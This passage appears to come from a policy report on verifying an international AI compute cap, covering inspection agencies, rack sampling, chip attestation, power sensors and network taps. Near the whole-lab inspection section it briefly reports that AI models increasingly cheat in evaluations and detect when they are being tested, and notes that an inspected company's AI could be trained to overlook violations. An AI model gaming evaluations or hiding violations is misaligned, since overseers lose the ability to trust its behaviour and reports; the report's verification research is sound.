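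The OPCW has other ways of investigating, but they require the host's help. In January 2026 its staff visited a Syrian military base to examine undeclared items that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW had agreed with the Syrian authorities to postpone the visit in 2025 because the area was unsafe, and had asked them to leave the items in place (OPCW, 2026). The Syrian government cooperated, but another might have used the delay to remove the items.

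The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation (CTBTO) relies mainly on sensors. Its planned network of 337 facilities detects shock waves, sound and radioactive traces from explosions. Floyd (2024) told the UN Security Council in *Statement From CTBTO Executive Secretary Dr Robert Floyd* that the network was 90% complete by March 2024. Host states own and operate the stations, but every member can see all the data. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. It has not done so, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

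If they do begin, a member will be able to request one on the basis of sensor data or its own national technical means, and the suspected state will have 72 hours to explain. At least 30 of the 51 council members must then vote in favour. The three agencies therefore differ in how easily a suspicion can lead to a visit:

| Type of visit | Who starts it | Vote needed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA access under the Additional Protocol | The agency | None | 24 hours, or 2 hours for buildings at a site that inspectors are already visiting |
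| OPCW challenge inspection | Any member | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before access |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any member | 30 of 51 to approve it | At least 24 hours before arrival in the country, after a council decision that may take four days |

A great power could keep inspectors out much more easily under the test-ban rule than under the OPCW rule. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote in either council. Under the OPCW rule, the great power would have to persuade 31 other states to vote against the inspection. Under the test-ban rule, it would need only 20 others to vote no or abstain if both it and its accuser sat on the council.

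A delay of several days also matters less after a nuclear test, because the test leaves radioactive traces and damaged rock. Under a compute cap, the test-ban procedure could at best help inspectors search for undeclared clusters, since even 24 hours' notice is too long to catch a run at a known site.

### An AI agency with automatic triggers

Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new agency for AI with three layers. The first is a monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that operators volunteer. The second is inspection, with routine visits to the largest sites and follow-up on anomalies and members' requests. The third is a right of challenge that certain anomalies trigger automatically, so no state has to make an accusation. The trigger is automatic because, they argue, formal challenge inspections go unused when a great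 power backs the suspected violator.

An automatic trigger is a rule that members agree on before anyone is under suspicion. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each might draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site should use around 14 megawatts. If the meter shows 20 megawatts for a full day and the operator can't convincingly explain the difference within another day, inspectors must visit the site. No government has to file a complaint, and the council does not vote.

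In this example, the extra 6 megawatts could power about 4,300 undeclared H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly a week. A rule that triggers within two days could therefore detect the run in progress. The agency would need other measurements to detect illegal training on the declared 10,000 chips, since their power use might look normal.

False alarms could take up much of the inspectors' time. If the agency watched 1,000 sites and each caused one false alarm every two years, it would have to make 500 extra visits a year. If each visit took nine inspectors three days, the visits would use 13,500 working days, about two-thirds of what 100 inspectors can work in a year. Members could set the trigger higher to reduce false alarms, but a cheat could then hide more chips below it.

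The agency's data may also be less reliable than the test-ban network's. An explosion in one country shakes the ground in others, so a host that tampered with its own station would still have to explain the readings abroad. A data centre's power use appears mainly on local meters, so the agency would need its own sealed meters, or at least a way to check the host's figures against satellite heat measurements. Even the test-ban network can miss low-yield explosions, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* suggests adding stations near former test ranges in Russia, China and the United States to address this. An AI agency would have a similar problem with small clusters.

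Leklem and Maheshwari worry that inspectors would have to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A compute cap avoids most of this problem because inspectors only have to establish how much training took place, though they would still need experts to do that.

### Pay, training and new procedures

Such experts are expensive. Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a small sum next to the price of a large data centre. It would be harder to get governments to approve salaries so far above those of other international officials. They are already reluctant to pay for existing agencies. Demand for the IAEA's services is increasing, but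 *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* has no nominal growth.

An agency with 100 inspectors would need only a few who can follow a training run, because electricians and technicians can check meters and count chips. But those few would have attractive offers from the companies they inspect. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, a rule that Leklem and Maheshwari blame for a loss of expertise. The same limit would force out at least 14 of the 100 inspectors a year on average, and many would take what they know about one company's data centre to another company. An AI agency should allow longer careers and pay people for a waiting period before they join the industry.

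The inspectors would also need real data centres to train in. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and only 11 completed it in the year to June 2025. Most of the agency's courses away from headquarters take place at members' nuclear facilities, with staff those members provide. An AI agency would similarly depend on the few countries and companies with large clusters, unless it bought one of its own.

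AI also changes faster than chemical weapons. The OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but Leklem and Maheshwari expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took from 2019 to 2024 to finalise an internal procedure for making its inspection plans for different states more consistent, even though this changed nobody's legal rights or duties. AI capabilities could change two to ten times in five years. A compute treaty should therefore fix the cap and the inspectors' basic rights, and let the agency's technical staff change sensors, triggers and checklists unless the council objects within a few weeks.

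### Great powers on the board

The easiest way for a great power to control an agency is to have a veto on its board. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods and decide by consensus. Under the same rule, one member could block updates to an AI agency's list of chips until the list was useless. The IAEA's board can decide by majority, which allowed it to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025 although Russia and China voted against.

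Majority voting makes it harder to suppress a finding, but does not force anyone to act on it. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Automatic triggers can send inspectors to a site without an accusation, but if China or the United States refuses to let them in, other governments still have to decide what to do.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that an international AI agency certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and that states without a certificate be unable to import advanced chips. This incentive could persuade many importing countries to cooperate, but it would give the rest of the world much less power over the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. China would probably regard the scheme as an extension of American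 export controls, which it does build on.

Great powers can also influence an agency by supplying its money, staff and equipment. The IAEA sends samples to laboratories in member states, including Russia, China and the United States, and some members supply cameras that they share with the agency. This saves money, and results from several countries are harder to fake. But an AI agency that got most of its experts and equipment from the United States would have trouble convincing China that it was neutral.

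### Members' inspectors on agency teams

The United States and China are unlikely to trust an agency completely, but a mixed design would not require them to. The agency would choose the sites, own the equipment, lead the team and write the report. At the largest data centres, a few member states could each add one inspector of their own. For example, a Chinese engineer would join the agency's team in Texas, and an American would join its team in Guizhou. These added inspectors would see the same evidence as the agency's staff and could add a dissent to the report. Only agency staff would inspect smaller sites.

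Under the test-ban treaty, the state that requests an inspection may propose an observer, and the inspected state should normally accept. If it refuses, the inspection report records the refusal. A compute treaty would need a stronger rule, because the United States or China might readily accept a recorded refusal to keep the other's engineer out. The treaty could let members reject individual observers but require them to accept someone.

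The members' inspectors would need a different legal status from the agency's. The test-ban treaty forbids agency staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, but a member's inspector would have the job of reporting to one. Keeping the two roles separate would protect the agency's independence. It would also ease the shortage of experts, since each government would pay its own engineers whatever it took to hire them.

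The mixed design brings back part of the espionage risk that an agency was supposed to remove, because Chinese and American officials would again enter each other's most sensitive sites. But each team would include one official from the rival country instead of nine, working under an agency leader who could control what that official copied. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements that let governments oversee AI laboratories, and creating an international inspectorate in the long term. A treaty between the United States and China could take this gradual approach by starting with mixed teams under a small joint secretariat, which could become an agency as other countries joined.

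## The case for sending human inspectors now

Mutual inspection and an inspection agency both depend on people who can enter a data centre and check what is there. Some researchers think governments could send inspectors soon, without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most methods for verifying an AI agreement still need years of research, but they are hopeful because physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, an inspector who sees a chip in its rack does not need the chip to report its own location, which today's chips probably cannot do securely. They assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to grant this access, but also that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evading the agreement.

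MIRI's *Summary* of this work (March 2026) claims that states could begin in-person inspections "almost immediately with current technology". Inspectors would count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras, all of which help establish where the chips are. But Scher and Thiergart expect that showing what the chips compute will be difficult even with access. A more optimistic essay, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), argues that inspectors could check this too if they worked inside the AI companies.

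### Bringing the chips into declared sites

Inspectors need to know where chips are before they can count them. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would give each member 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared sites and send a register to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them, and members would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could usually stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 chips would have to move the chips into larger facilities, where they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

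An appendix to the agreement sets a timetable by cluster size. Monitoring starts on day 1 at clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those above 1,000, and by day 100 at those above 100. The rest could take two years, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the agreement itself.

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense, since relatively few data centres hold most of the chips. But some smaller clusters could finish an illegal run before anyone watches them. At 40% utilisation, 2,900 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days, and 290 reach it in a hundred. One such run might be tolerable, because dozens of models above the cap already exist. A state using the delay to hide chips would be worse, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that risk. Under the timetable, teams must also be trained before the treaty takes effect, because they have to be at the major data centres on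 the first day to stop chips from leaving.

### Inspecting a declared site

Suppose a declared site holds 100,000 H100s in 3,125 racks of 32 chips each. The inspectors start with the register, which commits the host to specific numbers. They can compare those numbers with what they find at the site and with chip makers' sales records, since the register alone doesn't prove that the chips are there.

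The team then makes a baseline count of the chips. Nuclear inspectors check a facility's layout as well as the declared quantities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The same would make sense here, because chips behind a false wall would not appear in a count of declared racks. Inspectors would walk through every room on the floor plan, count the racks and open some or all of them. This would show how many chips were present on the day of the visit.

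Next, the inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. Without this check, a host could show them the same chips at two sites in one week. But someone could copy a label, and if the servers report the numbers electronically, the inspectors are trusting software that the host controls. Visiting several sites on the same day would make it harder to move chips between counts.

Seals on racks or servers show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. They do not prevent tampering, and a capable state might learn to replace a seal without leaving a trace. Scher and Thiergart expect seals and other tamper-evident measures to need one to five years of development, compared with less than one year for chip counts. Inspectors could use ordinary seals immediately, but other governments would have less reason to rely on them.

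A seal also can't reveal changes made before the inspectors arrived. To look for these, the team could take some chips to a laboratory and compare them with chips straight from the factory, though this may destroy the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance, the highest of which includes destructive testing of samples, short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, so inspectors could miss changes made by a skilled cheat.

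Between visits, cameras can record whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably install their own cameras rather than use the host's. If a camera fails for a night, the team has to repeat part of the baseline count, because the chips may no longer be the same ones.

Guards at the gates can also check what leaves. American inspectors did this at a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre. Unlike missiles, chips fit in a bag, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as vehicles. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any chips move and let inspectors watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. If 5% of the chips at the site failed in a year and nobody tracked them, the operator could write off 5,000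 chips, then repair some and use them elsewhere.

These steps all concern where the chips are. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors can first check their power use. A reading near zero shows that the chips are idle, but a high reading could mean either training or inference. Scher and Thiergart note that an operator might disguise training by running it about 20% slower. They suggest that inspectors read the code of an approved job while recording its power use, then compare later readings with that record. Inspectors would need to read the code again whenever the operator changed the job substantially.

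Network readings are more useful, since chips that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors can also limit this exchange. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes per second. For a model with 40 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments, stored as 16-bit numbers, is 80 gigabytes, which would take 0.2 seconds to send over the fast cables and 13 minutes over the slow ones. Text answers to customers need far less data, so the site could still provide them.

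Inspectors can check the cables by eye and with a camera, without seeing any code. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, and the cable limit could also obstruct legal work with images and video. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links outside. At 40% utilisation, one such group could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in a little over seven months. Members would therefore have to combine the cable limit with other checks or make the groups smaller.

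Permanent sensors on the power lines and cables would give better evidence, but people would still have to check that nobody had bypassed them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for such equipment, makes guards and wiring inspections a precondition for the whole system.

The MIRI agreement's last resort is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can verify this with much more confidence than anything else about the chips' use, because a chip without power cannot train a model. The drawback is that lawful services running on the chips also stop, although this gives the operator a strong reason to help the inspectors find another solution. The chips also remain in place, so if the host expelled the inspectors in the evening and restored the power, 100,000 H100s could reach the cap by morning.

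### How many racks to open

Opening all 3,125 racks would take a long time, and Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of the declared chips instead. Suppose that 5% of the racks are misdeclared, meaning that their contents do not match the register, for instance because someone has moved the chips to an undeclared site. A randomly chosen rack then has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all of n such racks are correct is (0.95)ⁿ, so:

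chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack ≈ 1 − (0.95)ⁿ

For 59 racks, (0.95)⁵⁹ is about 0.049, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 90 racks the chance is 99%. The total number of racks hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 59 would also be enough at a site ten times the size.

A state that knows the sample size can remove fewer chips. The table shows what this would mean at the example site if the missing chips ran elsewhere at 40% utilisation:

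| Racks misdeclared | Missing H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Racks to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,000 | 6 days | 59 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 29 days | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9½ months | about 2,000 |

For the bottom row, the simple formula gives about 3,000 racks. The true number is lower because inspectors do not open the same rack twice, which matters when they open most of the site. Three teams that each needed an hour per rack could open 59 racks in about 20 hours, but 2,000 racks would take them almost three months of eight-hour days. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect the removal of thousands of chips, but members would have to rely mainly on cameras and gate checks to detect the removal of a hundred.

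The formula assumes that the inspectors choose each rack at random and that the host cannot predict the choice. Opening 59 neighbouring racks would not work, because the misdeclared ones might all be at the other end of the hall. The host must also have no time to refill a rack between the choice and the check. If the team named its racks in the morning and reached the last ones the next day, the host could fill those with chips from racks outside the sample.

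It also assumes that inspectors recognise a misdeclared rack whenever they open one. If copied labels fooled them half the time, they would need to open 119 racks instead of 59. And the sample covers only racks on the register, so even opening all of them would not reveal a room that the host had left off the floor plan.

A misdeclared rack does not prove cheating. If 1% of the entries contained honest mistakes, a sample of 59 would include at least one 45% of the time. Members should agree in advance how quickly the host must explain a discrepancy and when the team may open more racks.

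### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers proposes checking what the chips are computing through whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read code, staff messages, work logs and records of computing use, but could not change files or stop jobs. They could also examine the hardware and question employees. AI Frontiers plays down the loss of secrets, arguing that states can already steal most of them.

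This is far more than outsiders get today. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that independent researchers testing new models often share a single online connection and soon reach its usage limit.

Human inspectors would help verify a compute cap mainly because they could see what the operations were for. Code shows whether a job is training or inference. Job records and stored models can show whether a hundred small runs all contributed to a single large one. If inspectors find an unexplained job, they can ask the engineer who started it.

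Inspectors could also check limits that counting chips cannot verify, such as a limit on AI systems that do AI research on their own. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI systems may work without supervision and make sure that only people can start training runs. Another limit could apply to post-training, the further training a model gets after the main run. Inspectors could read the training data and allow work on medicine, for example, while forbidding data that makes the model better at AI research.

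AI Frontiers also proposes that inspectors measure how much post-training has improved a model. This is less reliable than reading the data, because models may behave differently during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to detect when they are being evaluated.

An AI Frontiers essay argues that detecting forbidden training through human inspection may be "largely trivial", mainly because AI companies already keep extensive logs and often record employees' screens and keystrokes. The essay responds to sceptics who fear that a government could fake the evidence from its chips. But a government that can do that could also order a company to edit its logs or keep a second set of code.

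Faking all the evidence consistently would be harder than faking a single record. An illegal run on 10,000 chips for three days would normally appear in the job records and the electricity use, and engineers would probably discuss it when something broke. The company would have to remove or explain these traces while inspectors sat in the same office. This is a good reason to expect whole-lab inspection to catch careless cheating and many serious attempts, although nobody has measured how many.

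Whole-lab inspection works less well when the forbidden project is outside the inspected lab. A team at a military laboratory would leave no messages in a company's files, and the government could move a few of the company's best researchers there. Inspectors might notice that they had left, but would not know what they were working on. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by comparing chip sales with declared chips and by using satellite images and electricity data, so even whole-lab inspection depends on an accurate count of the chips.

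The amount of material is another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. One hundred inspectors could follow 50 each, but each inspector would have far too many messages and code changes to read. AI Frontiers suggests using AI systems, including the inspected company's own, to search the records. Inspectors should be wary of the company's systems, which it could train to overlook a violation. They would do better to bring a system that both governments have tested, though the host would then have to trust it with the company's records.

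### Checking limits on research

Some supporters of a cap want to restrict AI research as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Lowering the cap to keep up would make inspection ever harder, so their proposed agreement also bans research that makes training much more efficient.

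*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help to verify such a ban. Five, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors. These include resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, advance registration of research plans, and statements from several employees that no banned research is under way.

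The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, a precedent for resident auditors. But these inspectors work for the operator's own government, so the precedent is weak evidence of how a company would treat officials from a rival state. Interviews have a similar weakness, because the MIRI agreement lets a researcher's home state oversee them to prevent misconduct, and a researcher who knows about a secret government project is unlikely to mention it in front of an official.

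Scher expects automated code review to work better than human auditors at declared organisations. An AI system would read all the code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious, which would also protect more of the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to confirm that the system is given all the relevant code and that nobody can trick it into approving banned work.

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because it needs fewer chips. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. Eight is half the MIRI agreement's threshold for declared sites, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But the value of some ideas only becomes clear at larger scale, and testing those ideas is easier to detect because it takes more chips.

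Inspectors at declared sites could therefore look for the results of banned research. If a company submits training code that uses a method nobody has published or approved, the inspectors can ask where it was developed. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it stops a secret project from using declared chips to scale up its discoveries. The check would not help against a project with its own large cluster, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

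Overall, he concludes that it remains uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. A year earlier, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had called this a weak point of MIRI's plan. His conclusion differs from that of AI Frontiers partly because the two concern different kinds of project. Resident inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing research rules inside a large company that cooperates, but a small group with eight chips could ignore the rules unnoticed.

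### No trial at a data centre

Nobody appears to have published a trial of such an inspection at an AI data centre. Claims that inspections could begin immediately are judgments based on nuclear inspections and on how data centres work. They are plausible for counting chips and installing cameras, which are familiar tasks, but only arguments support them for whole-lab inspection.

Other sources are more cautious about timing. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Belfield puts trial audits and inspections of data centres late in his plan for an international AI agency, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. Even Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to test methods for verifying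 chip use before their agreement takes effect.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company announcements and found inconsistencies. The inconsistencies support independent checks of what states declare, but the comparison cannot show whether inspectors on the ground would find a missing rack.

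Nuclear arms control has a better model for a trial. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a practice inspection under an imaginary treaty that required states to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. The organisers wrote an inspection protocol, based their procedures on the CFE Treaty and the New START nuclear treaty, and prepared satellite images and radiation measurements.

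Two friendly governments could do the same at a data centre without waiting for a treaty. The host could secretly empty 5% of the racks, replace some labels and start a training run disguised as inference. A visiting team would open 59 racks, read the meters and search the logs. Several rounds would show how often the team recognised a false label and how long each step took, and the host could record which secrets the visitors had seen. A friendly host would not spend billions to deceive the visitors, so success would not prove that inspections work against a hostile state. But if the team still missed the empty racks or the disguised run, members would know they could not yet rely on human inspectors for those tasks.

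## The case for building measuring equipment first

An inspector who reads a company's training code to check compliance with the cap also learns how the company trains its models. Supporters of measuring equipment expect rival governments to refuse this, especially where a data centre also works for the armed forces or an intelligence service. They want devices that show whether a site is complying and reveal almost nothing else. The Oxford Martin School describes an ideal system in which the host keeps all its data private but can still prove that every computation followed the rules. No real system would achieve this fully, but the school's researchers think governments could get close. They regard human inspectors as a useful addition, but too unreliable and too much of a security risk to be the main basis of an agreement.

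*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the data links between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. If each layer caught a violation half of the time and they failed independently, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. But the layers could fail together. For example, analysing both tap and sensor data requires a small trusted cluster, and a flaw in its design could weaken both layers.

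The layers are also meant to detect projects larger than the smallest ones the draft treaties forbid. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, four times the MIRI agreement's limit. Equipment that reliably detects projects of that size could still miss a run just above the limit.

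### Reports from the chips and location checks

Outsiders can already verify the identity and control software of some AI chips. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its control software. The hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hash with its key, and an outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that data centres can already use this method to show that a chip is a real Nvidia product with the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, processes data in a protected area of the chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there.

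For a compute cap, the chips would also have to log their jobs. Software that both sides had approved could then add up the logs and check whether many small jobs had contributed to one large model, without showing anyone the model.

Both governments would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, because the US would rely on logs from Huawei's chips and China on logs from Nvidia's. The Oxford Martin School notes that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. It expects any new reporting function to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. At MIRI's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing 100,000 H100s would cost around $3 billion.

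The same secret key can help check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. The equipment would be cheap, because it needs only a few servers and some software. But both sides would have to trust that nobody had copied the key out of the chip.

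This check could show that a chip registered in Virginia had not gone to China. It would be less useful against a state that hides chips on its own territory, because a circle with a 200-kilometre radius has room for many undeclared clusters. Inspectors would still need to know which building the chip was in.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned trial that includes location monitoring. The company, which develops such equipment, will fit two servers with a component that confirms their identity and signs their power readings. A government-funded research institute will then try to defeat the system, using a test plan that Lucid Computing does not see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. The project is due to take 18 months and covers 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI agreement would allow outside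 a declared site. Lucid Computing says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips.

### Sensors on the power supply

If inspectors measure a chip's power use with their own sensor, they do not have to trust the chip's maker. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other activity. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only, and used it to raise an alarm when the current differed too much from those recordings. With this method, inspectors would not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training.

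Kimpson describes two earlier studies in which software fitted to examples of training was right 97% and 98% of the time, but in one of them, detection fell to 43% against a disguise the software had not seen before. Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Software fitted to examples of training also caught all 188, so this test does not show that Kimpson's method detects more.

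If each sensor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a large training run would set off thousands at once. But Kimpson's AI model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, so inspectors would need tests on large clusters before relying on the method.

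The monitor also depends on good recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a type of permitted work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor may later miss training without any sign that something is wrong. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what runs during the recording, so even this method requires people on site with access to the software. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

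Inspectors can also use power readings to estimate a site's total computation and compare it with the jobs the site has declared. Lucid Computing aims for an error of at most 10%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Members therefore could not enforce a cap this low with total power readings alone.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

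A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use taps, but a treaty would require one that prevents the host from slipping data past it and the inspectors from stealing data through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, describes a design for such a device.

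All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with technical details, some of which the sender can choose freely. A host could use those choices to send secret messages, so the gateway would overwrite them with random numbers. To generate these numbers, each side would commit to a value before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two, so neither side could control the result. The gateway would also release packets on a fixed schedule so that the host couldn't hide messages in their timing.

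A processor that the inspectors trust then computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter made of joined glass fibres gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The host can calculate the same hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else has left the building. Both sides can inspect the splitter, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The host keeps the original data, and the inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash.

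Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but their example data centre of 100,000 chips would send about 320,000. They note that other engineers have already built devices that clean packet headers at 100,000 megabits per second, and that the other components are on the market or well tested. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They estimate that storing a year of the example data centre's traffic would take at most about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

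The main weakness is that the host could hide information in small variations in the AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The models that a compute cap forbids can be much smaller. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes and could be sent out in less than five hours. These figures assume that the site is running at full capacity and that the host controls every answer, but the leak would still have to be far smaller before members could rely on the gateway.

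The gateway also can't directly detect training inside the data centre. It is meant to stop the host from getting the results out. That would make a secret model less useful, but the host would still have the model if it later expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The design assumes that the data centre has no other connection to the outside, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure.

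Taps on the links between chips would give more direct evidence of training, but these links carry far more data. Cankaya also notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is still unclear whether the signal would be strong enough after a splitter divides it. Cankaya suggests starting with an inference-only demonstration. This would be a useful test of the equipment, but a compute cap ultimately needs taps that can handle training.

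### Recomputing a sample of the work

A hash proves that the host has not changed its records since the inspectors received it, but the records may still misstate what the chips did. To check them, inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the host supplies the data behind them, along with the model, settings and type of hardware it used. A separate computer checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the calculation. If it gets the same answer, the record is probably true.

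The arithmetic for checking records at random is the same as for opening racks at random. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work is the output of 100 chips, which would take nine and a half months to reach the cap. Inspectors could therefore spread the 3,200 checks over most of a year.

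Recomputing inference also takes little computing power. If each hash covers 100 tokens of answers, the 3,200 checks cover 320,000 tokens. At the 2,000 tokens per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, one chip could generate them in under three minutes, plus some time to read the customers' questions. Training takes more computing power to repeat. Ten seconds of training on 10,000 chips would take 100 chips about 17 minutes to repeat.

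But sampling can only find false records, and an operator could leave a job out of the records. Inspectors would therefore also have to show that the declared work had used nearly all of the chips' capacity. Power sensors could help, though an error of 10% would be far too large.

A mismatch between the original and recomputed results would not prove cheating, either. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can use that tolerance to hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. If other developers adopted such software, recomputation would be more reliable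 and cheats could hide less information in the answers.

As with misdeclared racks, members would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if members treated every technical fault as a violation, but cheating would be easy if they accepted every fault as an excuse.

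The working paper relies on deterrence, the idea that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, is greater than the expected gain. Occasional sampling is therefore enough to deter many violations. But a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model may accept a high risk of getting caught, particularly if the other members would respond only by leaving the treaty too.

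### A data centre that both sides have checked

The recomputation has to run on computers that have access to the host's secrets. The Oxford Martin School proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The host would send in its models and training data, approved software would test them against the rules, and only the result would come out. No government could look at the data inside. The parties would have to agree on where to put the building, since the country it stood in could seize it.

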